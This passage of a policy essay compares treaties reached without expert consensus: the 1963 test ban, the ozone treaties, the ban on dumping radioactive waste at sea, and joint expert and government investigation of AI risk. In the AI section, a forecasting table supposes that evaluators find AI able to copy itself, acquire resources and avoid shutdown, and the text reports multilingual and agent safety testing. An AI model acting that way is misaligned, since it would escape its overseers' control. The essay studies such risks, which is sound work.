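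Better seismology might not have been enough for a full ban. Kennedy probably lacked the votes in the Senate, and the American military wanted to keep testing. Scientists could estimate the chance of detecting a five-kiloton test, but governments had to decide whether that chance was high enough.

### A treaty without underground tests

A partial ban had been under discussion for years. The American officials who discussed the Hardtack data in December 1958 had a paper that listed a ban on atmospheric tests as an option. According to the paper, such a ban would address the worldwide concern about fallout but would probably have little effect on weapons development in the long run. Eisenhower proposed an atmospheric ban in April 1959, and Khrushchev rejected it because testing would continue underground and in space. The United States and Britain proposed a partial ban again in 1961 and 1962.

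On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would accept a partial ban. Averell Harriman, Kennedy's envoy, met him in Moscow on 15 July. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev refused to allow even one inspection and saw no need for the two sides' scientists to meet, since a partial ban involved no inspections. The negotiators agreed on a text ten days later. The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Countries can test underground as long as no radioactive debris leaves their territory. The treaty has five short articles and provides for no control posts, inspectors or international organisation, so each country monitors the others with its own instruments.

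The negotiators still relied on one point the experts had agreed on in 1958, that explosions in the air and the oceans are easy to detect. An American panel had judged in 1962 that tests in space would be difficult to detect, but the three governments banned them anyway, presumably because they saw little to gain from testing there secretly.

The treaty also required little sacrifice from the governments that signed it. Both superpowers had learned to test underground, which had made a full ban hard to verify but let them stop testing in the atmosphere without giving up new weapons. Higuchi's *Political Fallout* recounts how American opponents of arms control had developed underground testing to contain fallout without stopping all tests. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that an extensive programme of underground tests continue.

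### Fallout, Cuba and China

Fallout became a public issue in 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. Experts knew that tests spread radioactive material around the world, but they disagreed about how much harm it did. The chemist Linus Pauling predicted more deaths from cancer if testing continued, while Teller concluded that smoking would shorten lives far more than fallout would. In 1956 American and British scientific committees gave similar reassurances about genetic damage but differed sharply on the cancer risk from strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout.

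The United Nations set up its own scientific committee on radiation. UNEP's *Radiation Effects and Sources* (2016) describes that committee's first report as the scientific basis for the 1963 treaty. According to Higuchi, the United States and Britain tried to guide the committee towards a reassuring conclusion in that report, and Japanese and Soviet scientists resisted.

Local campaigns probably did more to undermine official reassurances. While the nuclear powers paused testing, scientists and residents in places such as Minnesota and Wales measured the radioactivity in their food and drink and found unusually contaminated wheat and milk. Officials had to admit that they lacked enough scientific evidence for their safety claims. In the autumn of 1961, the Soviet Union resumed testing with a series that included the largest bomb ever exploded. The United States followed, and in 1962 the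 four nuclear powers, which by then included France, conducted a record 178 tests, according to the encyclopedia entry *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. According to the minutes of one White House meeting that year, everyone except Kennedy seemed to think radiation in milk was "no real problem".

The Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *How Science and Advocacy Ended Dangerous Nuclear Testing in the United States* that public opposition convinced leaders to sign the treaty. As a campaign group, it has reason to emphasise what campaigns can do. Fear of fallout had been strong for years and had not prevented the tests of 1961 and 1962, so it cannot by itself explain when the treaty was signed. It better explains which tests the treaty covered. Khrushchev told Harriman that a test ban would assure the public that contamination of the atmosphere had ended, even though the arms race would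 continue.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 explains more of the timing. Kennedy and Khrushchev wrote to each other about arms control as the crisis ended. Their talks on inspections failed in January 1963, but in June their governments agreed on the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The danger of war had made both leaders want an agreement, but it had not brought them closer on inspections.

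Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes Harriman's theory, formed during the Moscow talks, that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to join the treaty in order to isolate China. Kennedy hoped that a test ban would help stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. The treaty was an incompletely theorised agreement, since the two leaders could sign the same text for different reasons.

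### What the treaty changed

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing weapons in the atmosphere. The UN committee's *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* lists 543 atmospheric tests by all countries between 1945 and 1980, most of them before the treaty. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but Higuchi notes that no newly declared nuclear power has done so. The average person's yearly radiation dose from global fallout has fallen by more than 90% since 1963. The dose from tritium, one of the radioactive substances involved, fell from 7.2 microsieverts in 1962 to 0.01 in 1999, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment.

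Underground testing, by contrast, increased. Only one underground test had taken place before the 1958 conference. In the three decades after the talks failed to produce a full ban, six countries carried out more than 1,500, or about one a week. Richards and Zavales consider the treaty an environmental success but think it had little effect on the development of nuclear weapons.

The treaty is a fairly strong precedent for agreement without expert consensus. When the three governments signed it, scientists still disagreed about the harm from fallout and about whether a ban on underground tests could be verified. The treaty also changed behaviour. Between September 1961 and December 1962, the nuclear powers had exploded more megatons than in any comparable period. The three signatories then gave up atmospheric tests, though having just completed large test series made this easier. The treaty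 has lasted for more than 60 years and outlived the Soviet Union. By contrast, the experts' agreement of 1958 was in dispute within months, and the testing pause that followed it collapsed in 1961.

Whether the treaty led to stronger rules is less clear. Bethe welcomed it as a useful first step, and the superpowers later concluded treaties on outer space in 1967 and on the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968. But they did not limit underground tests until 1974, and then only to 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Apart from a brief attempt in the late 1970s, negotiations on a full ban did not resume until 1994. Higuchi argues that moving the tests underground hid the continuing harm of the arms race from public view. This supports the sceptics' fear about modest agreements, because the treaty removed the particular harm that had caused most of the public pressure. Even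 so, the realistic alternative in 1963 was probably no ban at all.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

Scientists continued to work on verification during the long gap in negotiations. In 1976, at Sweden's initiative, the multilateral disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design a system for exchanging seismic data between countries. The group did not have to decide whether the system would be good enough for a treaty, the political question that scientists had been drawn into in 1959.

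It also had far better evidence. The failure of the early talks had led the United States to increase its seismology funding more than thirtyfold, and a new worldwide network of about 125 standard stations had recorded earthquakes and nuclear explosions since the early 1960s. The group tested its own designs in international exercises in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995. One design for the 1995 exercise had about 50 stations, fewer than a third as many as the experts had recommended in 1958. Richards and Zavales report that such a network was expected to detect events down to magnitude 3 to 3.5 in much of Eurasia and North America, which is below the magnitude that either 1959 formula gives for an ordinary one-kiloton test.

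The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996, less than three years after negotiations began. Its monitoring system, like that design, has a core of 50 seismic stations. The treaty also settles the old argument between automatic inspections and a veto by requiring 30 votes on a council of 51 states to approve an inspection. The end of the Cold War did more than the group to bring governments into negotiations, but by then their scientists had already operated much of the system together.

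The 1996 treaty is therefore a better example of what patient technical cooperation can contribute than of agreement while experts still disagree. It is not yet in force because states including the United States and China still have to ratify it. When the US Senate rejected it in 1999, opponents again argued that small tests might escape detection.

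## Treaties that began as agreements to study: ozone and radioactive waste at sea

In 1958 the American government wanted scientists to settle the technical questions before it accepted any limits. Governments at first took a similar approach to two environmental disputes of the 1980s, over whether certain industrial gases were destroying the ozone layer and whether radioactive waste could be safely dumped in the deep ocean. They agreed to study both questions, and about ten years later they had agreed to end production of the gases and dumping of the waste. Research settled most of the dispute about ozone, but governments banned the dumping even though research had settled very little about its safety.

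### Forecasts of ozone loss before 1985

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners, drift upwards until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Rowland and Molina predicted that ozone would decline by 7 to 13% over the next century, according to *The Hole Story* (1992), which doubted the more alarming claims and appeared in the libertarian magazine *Reason*.

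Official forecasts then rose and fell. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual ozone loss at 7.5% in 1976 and 16.5% in 1979. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that a British government study described such estimates as being of doubtful significance because scientists understood the process so poorly. A United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) committee for comparing national findings considered both countries' work in Paris in November 1979 (UNEP, *Assessment of Ozone Layer Depletion and Its Impacts*, 1979). The American academy lowered its estimate to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. Reason notes that by then it also thought total ozone might increase. The atmospheric scientist Guy Brasseur compared reports from several official bodies and found that some "sharply differed".

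Ozone could increase because other gases were also accumulating, including carbon dioxide, which cools the upper atmosphere and so slows the reactions that destroy ozone. In the 1985 international assessment, which the US ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA helped sponsor, some simple models showed ozone rising even if CFC use continued. More detailed models, which included latitude as well as altitude, predicted that losses would vary greatly around the world.

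Measurements could not yet show whether the amount of ozone was changing. In 1981 UNEP published trends for 1970–79 from three groups, one of them at Du Pont, the largest CFC manufacturer. The groups estimated that ozone had increased by 0.8%, 1.7% and 1.0%, but each margin of error included zero.

The manufacturers had followed the question since July 1972, when Du Pont invited CFC makers worldwide to a seminar on the ecology of their products. *Effect of CFCs on the Atmosphere* (1985) set out their position as of June 1985. They said the theory deserved serious concern, but they wanted a scientific consensus based on convincing measurements, "not theory alone". They also said there was time to make those measurements without significant risk to the public.

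### The Vienna Convention

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It is a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and provides for research and meetings but leaves specific limits to later protocols. In UNEP's *Article 2*, the parties promised to cooperate in observation, research and the exchange of information, and to take "appropriate measures" against harm that resulted, or was likely to result, from human changes to the ozone layer. The word "likely" meant that governments did not have to wait for proof, but the convention did not require any country to cut any chemical by a given date.

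The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had proposed to ban most CFCs in spray cans, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity. Each side already had its preferred policy at home and wanted the other to adopt it. They could not agree, so they signed the convention without limits on CFCs and planned to finish negotiating a protocol by 1987.

The convention alone changed little except research, and countries kept making CFCs. But it committed governments to keep meeting. Soon afterwards, in May 1985, British Antarctic Survey scientists reported that October ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. None of the models had predicted this "ozone hole".

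### What was still unproven in 1987

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* on 16 September 1987. By then, most scientists accepted that CFCs could destroy ozone. They had not shown that CFCs had already reduced it worldwide, and they disagreed about the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. Some blamed chlorine, while others suspected a change in air circulation or nitrogen compounds formed during a peak in solar activity. American research aircraft were flying into the hole from Chile in the weeks around the signing, but their first results came out about two weeks after it.

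The negotiators left the hole out of their calculations because nobody could yet explain it. They relied on models, which predicted modest ozone losses if CFC emissions stayed level and serious ones if emissions kept growing. The Protocol is a qualified example of agreement without expert consensus, because experts agreed on how the damage could happen but disputed its size, its timing and even whether it had already appeared.

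Industrialised countries promised to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 20% below that level from July 1993 and 50% below it from July 1998, with similar limits on production. For halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, they agreed only to a freeze, from 1992. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals could delay each step by ten years. The parties also agreed to stop trading in the chemicals with countries that did not join, so that no country could profit by staying out.

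Under the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the parties could cancel the last and largest cut by a two-thirds majority of those voting, as long as that majority represented at least two-thirds of total consumption. They had to consider the latest scientific assessment when they decided. Governments that doubted the theory could therefore sign in the hope that research would spare them that cut, while worried governments could expect the same research to justify going further.

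### Assessment and adjustment

The parties had to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years afterwards, and to convene panels of experts at least a year before each review. The experts cover technology and economics as well as atmospheric science, so governments learn both what a cut would cost and what it would achieve.

After an assessment, the parties can use a procedure called "adjustment" to change the size and timing of cuts in any chemical the Protocol already controls. They must first seek consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting can decide. In the 1987 version, this majority also had to represent at least half of total consumption, which protected the biggest users. Tightening the limits was still easier than cancelling the 50% cut, which needed the support of countries with two-thirds of consumption. Under the later rule,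 published by UNEP, the two-thirds must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others, so either group can block a change.

Under UNEP's text of the Protocol, an adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice. No parliament has to ratify it. In international law, a new obligation normally binds only the states that accept it. Governments could tolerate this exception because the power is narrow. It applies to chemicals they have already agreed to restrict, and a country that cannot accept a decision can eventually withdraw from the treaty. To control a new chemical, the parties have used amendments, which bind only the countries that ratify them.

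### The limits of 1990 and 1992

The aircraft measurements from 1987 showed that ozone fell sharply where a reactive form of chlorine increased. In March 1988 an international panel of more than 100 scientists concluded that chlorine from human sources was the main cause of the hole. It also found that ozone over much of the northern hemisphere had fallen by about 2 or 3% since 1969. The industry had asked for this kind of measurement in 1985, and within days of the panel's conclusions Du Pont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

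The experts' first assessment under the Protocol followed in 1989. According to NOAA, one chapter drew heavily on a study that fifteen CFC manufacturers had sponsored, in which more than 50 scientists examined possible substitutes. The UN's *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone* records that the parties then adopted adjustments at their second meeting, in London in 1990, and their fourth, in Copenhagen in 1992.

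| Meeting | Cuts in the original five CFCs from the 1986 level, industrialised countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from July 1989; 20% from July 1993; 50% from July 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995; 85% from 1997; 100% from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% from 1994; 100% from 1996 |

In five years the parties went from a plan to halve CFCs by 1998 to a plan to eliminate them by 1996, apart from a few essential uses. In London they also amended the treaty to add other chemicals and to create a fund that pays developing countries' costs. The preamble they approved there, in UNEP's *Annex II* (1990), makes elimination the ultimate objective "on the basis of developments in scientific knowledge".

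### Other explanations for the success

Favourable circumstances may explain part of the success of the ozone treaties, which are often held up as a model. Few companies made CFCs, and Du Pont alone had about a quarter of the market, so governments could negotiate with most of the industry at once and count its output fairly easily. The United States also pressed hard for an agreement. Reason describes it as the first country to ban CFCs as aerosol propellants, in 1978, and American manufacturers did not want further limits that foreign competitors escaped. Some members of Congress threatened to restrict imports from countries that did not act.

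These conditions made an agreement easier, but they do not explain its timing. There were just as few manufacturers in March 1985, when the United States already wanted controls but the talks produced none. The discovery of the ozone hole and new forecasts of growing emissions came between that failure and the agreement in Montreal, and American industry dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986.

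Manufacturers had promising substitutes for CFCs in 1987 but were still testing their safety in 1989, so governments signed the Montreal Protocol before they knew how well the substitutes would work. Companies had little reason to develop more expensive gases while CFCs remained legal. The Protocol created a market for the substitutes, which then made stricter limits cheaper. By 1990 both the scientific evidence and the cost favoured a phase-out, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

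The low cost of acting, relative to the possible harm, was probably important from the start. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Protocol's benefits to the United States would exceed its costs more than a hundredfold, mainly because fewer people would die of skin cancer. At that ratio, even a government that gave the theory only a small chance of being right could justify signing.

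The agreement changed behaviour on a large scale. The world used more than a million tonnes of CFCs a year in the late 1980s, and by 2010, the deadline for developing countries, reported production had almost ended. Some countries would have made cuts anyway, as the American ban on CFCs in spray cans suggests, but Europe and Japan had planned nothing close to a phase-out. Every member of the UN has since joined. The treaty also survived a serious violation. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had risen, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again soon afterwards.

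The ozone agreement also led to stronger rules, more clearly than almost any other modest agreement. However, scientists had largely converged by 1990, so the later phase-outs of ozone-depleting chemicals show that governments can strengthen a treaty quickly in response to new evidence, not that they will accept a phase-out while experts disagree. During the disagreement, they accepted only the research programme of 1985 and the conditional halving of CFCs in 1987.

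### Radioactive waste and the suspension of 1983

Thirteen countries put radioactive waste into the sea between 1946 and 1993. The London Dumping Convention of 1972 had two lists of waste, according to *Sea disposal of radioactive wastes* (Sjoblom and Linsley, 1994), a history by two staff members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). High-level waste, such as spent reactor fuel, was on the "black" list and could not be dumped. Less radioactive waste was on the "grey" list. A government could issue a special permit to dump it, but was supposed to take full account of the IAEA's advice on sites and methods.

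By 1982, Europeans had sunk more than 150,000 tonnes of this waste in containers in the north-east Atlantic, according to OSPAR, the commission that oversees the marine environment there. Britain accounted for over three-quarters of the radioactivity dumped in the Atlantic. Dumping was growing and peaked in the early 1980s. Japan had announced plans to dump low-level waste, which alarmed Pacific islanders, and Greenpeace had been campaigning against dumping since the late 1970s.

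At the parties' meeting in February 1983, some of them proposed banning all dumping of radioactive waste. The meeting instead voted for a voluntary suspension while independent experts reviewed whether the practice was safe. The British government, whose country was the main dumper, did not intend to comply. Hansard's *HC Deb 14 April 1983 vol 40 cc452-3W* (1983) records a minister's answer to a parliamentary question about the moratorium: "No such moratorium is in force." The minister explained that the resolution did not alter the convention, which still allowed dumping. The suspension still took effect, partly because a trade union enforced it. British seamen and other transport workers refused to handle the waste that summer, and the ship did not sail.

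### A review that settled neither side's case

The experts reported in 1985 that, under the accepted principles of radiation protection, they had found no scientific or technical grounds for treating sea dumping differently from other ways of disposing of the waste. They also acknowledged that they lacked some of the information needed for a precise assessment. According to Sjoblom and Linsley, the parties generally agreed that the report had shown neither that dumping was dangerous nor that it was harmless.

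Under the original convention, this result would have favoured the countries that wanted to dump, because the waste was on the grey list and opponents of dumping had not shown that it belonged on the black list. But the parties voted to continue the suspension until they had completed further studies, without setting a date. The International Maritime Organization's *Resolution LDC.21(9) Dumping of Radioactive Wastes at Sea* called for these studies to compare dumping with disposal on land and examine its political, legal, economic and social aspects. They would also consider whether anyone could prove that dumping "will not harm human life and/or cause significant damage to the marine environment".

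That request moved the burden of proof, although the evidence had not changed. In 1982 a country could dump waste unless others showed that it was dangerous, but after 1985 it had to wait for studies that might show it was safe. Those studies were unlikely ever to give a clear answer. Radiation protection is based on the assumption that even a very small dose adds some risk of cancer, so no survey of the seabed could prove that the risk was zero.

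Supporters of dumping could reasonably object that disposal on land would fail the same test. They could also point to the small quantities dumped. *Radwaste Disposal and the Global Ocean Dumping Convention* (Ringius, 1992) cites a calculation that atmospheric nuclear tests between 1954 and 1962 had added over 3,000 times as much radioactivity to the oceans as dumping had. The scientists who made the calculation warned that this did not make dumping safe, since some radioactive substances are much more harmful than others. Opponents also had an argument that did not depend on the size of the risk: the countries that dumped received the benefit, while any harm would fall partly on countries that had never consented. The 1985 panel had accepted that social factors might in the end outweigh scientific ones.

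### The ban of 1993

A new intergovernmental panel spent seven years on the wider questions. Sjoblom and Linsley write that entrenched positions made its scientific work difficult and its conclusions ambiguous. Governments on opposite sides cited its 1993 report in support of their positions. Sjoblom and Linsley add that none of the technical evidence pointed to significant harm from the proper dumping of solid low-level waste. IAEA staff had some interest in defending the dumping guidelines, which the agency had written, but the 1985 panel had reached a similar view.

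The politics changed more than the science. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it emerged that the Soviet navy had secretly dumped waste in the Arctic and the Pacific for decades, including reactors still containing damaged fuel. This waste accounted for about two-thirds of the radioactivity that countries had dumped at sea. In October 1993, a month before the parties were to meet, Russia dumped liquid waste in the Sea of Japan. The United States and Japan then backed a ban.

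The parties adopted the ban on 12 November 1993, with Britain, France, Belgium, Russia and China abstaining. The *Amendments to the Annexes to the Convention* (1993) put all radioactive waste on the black list, except for materials whose radioactivity is low enough for the IAEA to consider them exempt. Within 25 years, and every 25 years after that, the parties must complete a scientific study and review the ban in light of it. In principle they can reverse the ban, but a country that wants to resume dumping would need a two-thirds majority.

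The convention let parties opt out of the ban within 100 days, and Russia did. The Independent noted that Britain, France and Belgium had little to gain from opting out too, because another treaty already barred them from dumping for 15 years. Russia eventually accepted the ban, the last of the 81 parties to do so, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

Ringius, who studied the earlier decisions, argues that neither scientists nor the self-interest of states can explain them, and credits a coalition of environmentalists and sympathetic governments working across borders. In a review of Ringius's later book, Umar Karim Mirza attributes both the original convention and the 1993 ban to political entrepreneurs and "powerful but highly oversimplified public ideas". Parmentier (1999), a participant in the campaign and head of Greenpeace International's political unit, similarly describes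 it in *Greenpeace and the Dumping of Wastes at Sea* as a case of intervention by non-state actors in international affairs.

### Why research worked differently in the two cases

Measurements could settle the ozone question because the rival theories of the Antarctic hole made different predictions about the air inside it, and a few weeks of flights could show which was right. The dispute over dumping radioactive waste at sea was largely about how much risk was acceptable and who was entitled to impose it. More data could narrow the estimates of harm, but both sides already knew the harm was probably small and uncertain. Seven more years of study gave governments time to change their minds for other reasons.

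It also mattered whether the activity continued during the research. Manufacturers went on selling CFCs while scientists studied them, so delay suited the sceptics and added to damage that nobody could quickly undo, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. Dumping of radioactive waste stopped during the review, so its opponents had no reason to hurry the experts. An agreement to investigate is seldom neutral, because governments that cannot agree about a danger still have to decide whether the activity continues in the meantime. In London, that decision helped the opponents of dumping more than any of the panel's findings did.

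By the four tests, the waste agreements did well, though less clearly than the ozone treaties. In 1983, 1985 and 1993, experts and governments had not agreed that dumping was dangerous. The suspension, with help from the unions, ended a growing practice in western Europe, but it did not stop the Soviet Union, which had belonged to the convention since 1976 and concealed its dumping. The 1993 ban required little more of the countries that had already stopped. It has lasted, and Maritime Cyprus, citing the IMO, reported that no party was known to have deliberately dumped radioactive waste since. The parties kept the ban in place when they finished their first 25-year review in 2016, according to the IMO's *Governments reaffirm commitment to protect marine environment* (2016).

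The rules also became stronger at each step, from a voluntary pause to an open-ended one and then to a binding prohibition. Supporters of modest agreements can fairly claim this as a success. But a government that expects to lose from such a sequence will also notice that Britain accepted an expert review in 1983, received findings that broadly supported its position, and never dumped radioactive waste at sea again.

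## Joint investigation of AI risk by experts and governments who disagree

People who disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe have tried to investigate it together, although nobody can measure it the way aircraft measured the chemistry of the ozone hole. Forecasters and AI researchers have spent weeks looking for evidence that would change one another's minds, but the forecasters' estimates barely moved. Government institutes have tested AI models jointly and agreed on some testing methods, mostly by leaving the question of catastrophe aside.

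### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree work together and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk after a disappointing forecasting tournament in 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in that tournament did not materially change the views of either specialists or superforecasters, even though both had incentives to share their best arguments. Some critics suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk. Others thought the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

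The institute designed the new project partly to test these explanations. It recruited 22 people in two equal groups (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The sceptics had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and had given good reasons for their forecasts. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. For the concerned group, the institute wanted people likely to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, and chose AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well.

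All participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept humanity's population below one million or its yearly output below $1 trillion for a million years. This definition excludes a future in which AI rules over billions of people, which many researchers would also call a catastrophe.

The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read essays on AI risk, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists. The two groups debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view. The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and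 whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. The institute selected 33 of about 250 ideas for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts that took about an hour.

| Estimated chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start: median | Start: range | End: median | End: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 4–65% | 20% | 2.4–55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.0000001–3% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |

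The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously. GPT-4 had come out in March, and regulators were starting to react.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked each side for the other's best arguments, the answers closely matched what the other side would have said. The concerned group knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be hard and would require many things to go wrong in a short time. The sceptics knew that the concerned group considered AI difficult to control and expected competition to make companies careless. Most people on both sides were content with the other group, though three of the eleven concerned participants and one sceptic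 were dissatisfied.

The groups were closer on some other questions. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% among the concerned and 90% among the sceptics. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group saw a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very unhappy, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. They disagreed mostly about timing, with the median concerned participant expecting AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045 and the median sceptic by 2450. This is only mildly encouraging for treaty negotiators, since governments rarely give up anything now to prevent harm several centuries away.

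### Which evidence would narrow the gap

For each crux, participants estimated how likely it was to be true and how likely a catastrophe would be if it were. The table gives some of the median answers. The medians in a row come from different people, so they do not combine exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk if it happens / does not: concerned | Risk if it happens / does not: sceptics |
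|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The US and China belong to a well-funded intergovernmental body for AI safety | 25% | 15% | 17% / 22.2% | 0.1% / 0.12% |

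The first event was the best candidate for bringing the sides together. It would occur if METR, which evaluates AI models, or a similar group concluded that leading models can do all three things outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues paired every concerned participant with every sceptic, and for 49 of the 121 pairs this question would reduce disagreement more than any other that resolves by 2030.

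The reduction is still small. In one typical pair, the sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the gap would grow to about 30.3 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic only slightly. If they did not, it would shrink to 19.2. Combining the pair's forecasts gives the finding a 22.2% chance, so the expected gap is

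0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points,

about one point less than before. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues use for their main results, this question removes 5.35% of the pair's disagreement.

So the sides would come closer mainly if investigators searched for years and found nothing. But governments can agree on a measure without agreeing on the risk, as the arithmetic in the first section shows. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. If a measure were worthwhile at any risk above 0.5%, the sceptic would then support it, even though the two sides' estimates would still be far apart. Rosenberg and colleagues measured how far beliefs would converge, which may understate how useful joint tests could be to negotiators.

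The forecasts are not very reliable. With only 22 participants, the ranking of many questions could be due to chance. The concerned group considered a scenario in which AI kills growing numbers of people in two separate incidents. Their median estimate of the probability of catastrophe after such events was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, and 17% after about an hour. People may also react differently in 2030 than they predicted in 2023. Several concerned participants expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, but became less worried within weeks when governments started paying attention.

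### Later evidence on changing minds

The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have repeated the exercise, even though AI has advanced a great deal since 2023. It suggested that a future attempt might work better with fewer participants, more time and meetings in person. Its closest follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, examined 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Neither group's record therefore makes it the better guide to 2100. Both could also be wrong in the same direction. The experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

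More questions from the tournament resolve in 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, these will help show whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead have different views on long-term risks. Even a clear winner would not fully settle the disagreement, since someone can be right about AI in 2030 and wrong about 2100.

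Adversarial collaborations on other subjects have a somewhat better record. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 of them. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated. Many of the scholars better understood when each theory held. All of them had completed their projects, so the survey leaves out collaborations that broke down. They could also usually run an experiment, whereas the participants in the AI project could only exchange arguments and forecasts about future events.

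A single persuasive event can move people further, at least if they are new to the subject. At the Harvard event described earlier, Kestin and Soares asked the same questions before and after a 13-minute talk, a 35-minute moderated conversation and a short audience discussion. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the average rose by about six points. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 raised it and six lowered it. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments before, nine raised their estimates. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

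This was a small, self-selected audience, and Soares was both the speaker and an author of the survey. Kestin raised counterarguments, but no sceptic had equal time to make the opposite case. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may have felt pressure to give the answer the talk had argued for. The result is weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous, but it fits the institute's experience that people who already know the arguments seldom change their minds when they hear them again. The experts and officials who advise on a treaty mostly know the arguments already, so negotiators should not count on discussion alone to bring them to agreement.

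### The network of national institutes

Governments established their own forum for joint investigation in November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links the public bodies that test advanced AI. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

The network's first joint test, a pilot on one of Meta's models, showed that small differences in how institutes run a test can have a large effect on the results. Later exercises focused on this problem. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union,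 France, Kenya and South Korea took part. The testers gave two models more than 6,000 translated prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime, in ten languages including Mandarin, Farsi and Kiswahili.

The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. The institutes also found that a literal translation can miss what makes a request harmful in a particular culture, and that AI graders do not always agree with human graders. They concluded that human graders need clearer instructions too. A government that relied on an English test with automatic grading could therefore misjudge how safe a model is for its own citizens.

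The same three countries led an exercise on AI agents, published in July 2025. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), also from the Australian department, lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity among the areas the exercise covered. Agents are harder to test than chatbots because they take many steps and use tools, so an agent can look safe because it made mistakes while attempting a harmful task. The institutes mainly studied testing methods and did not try to rank models or judge how dangerous they were.

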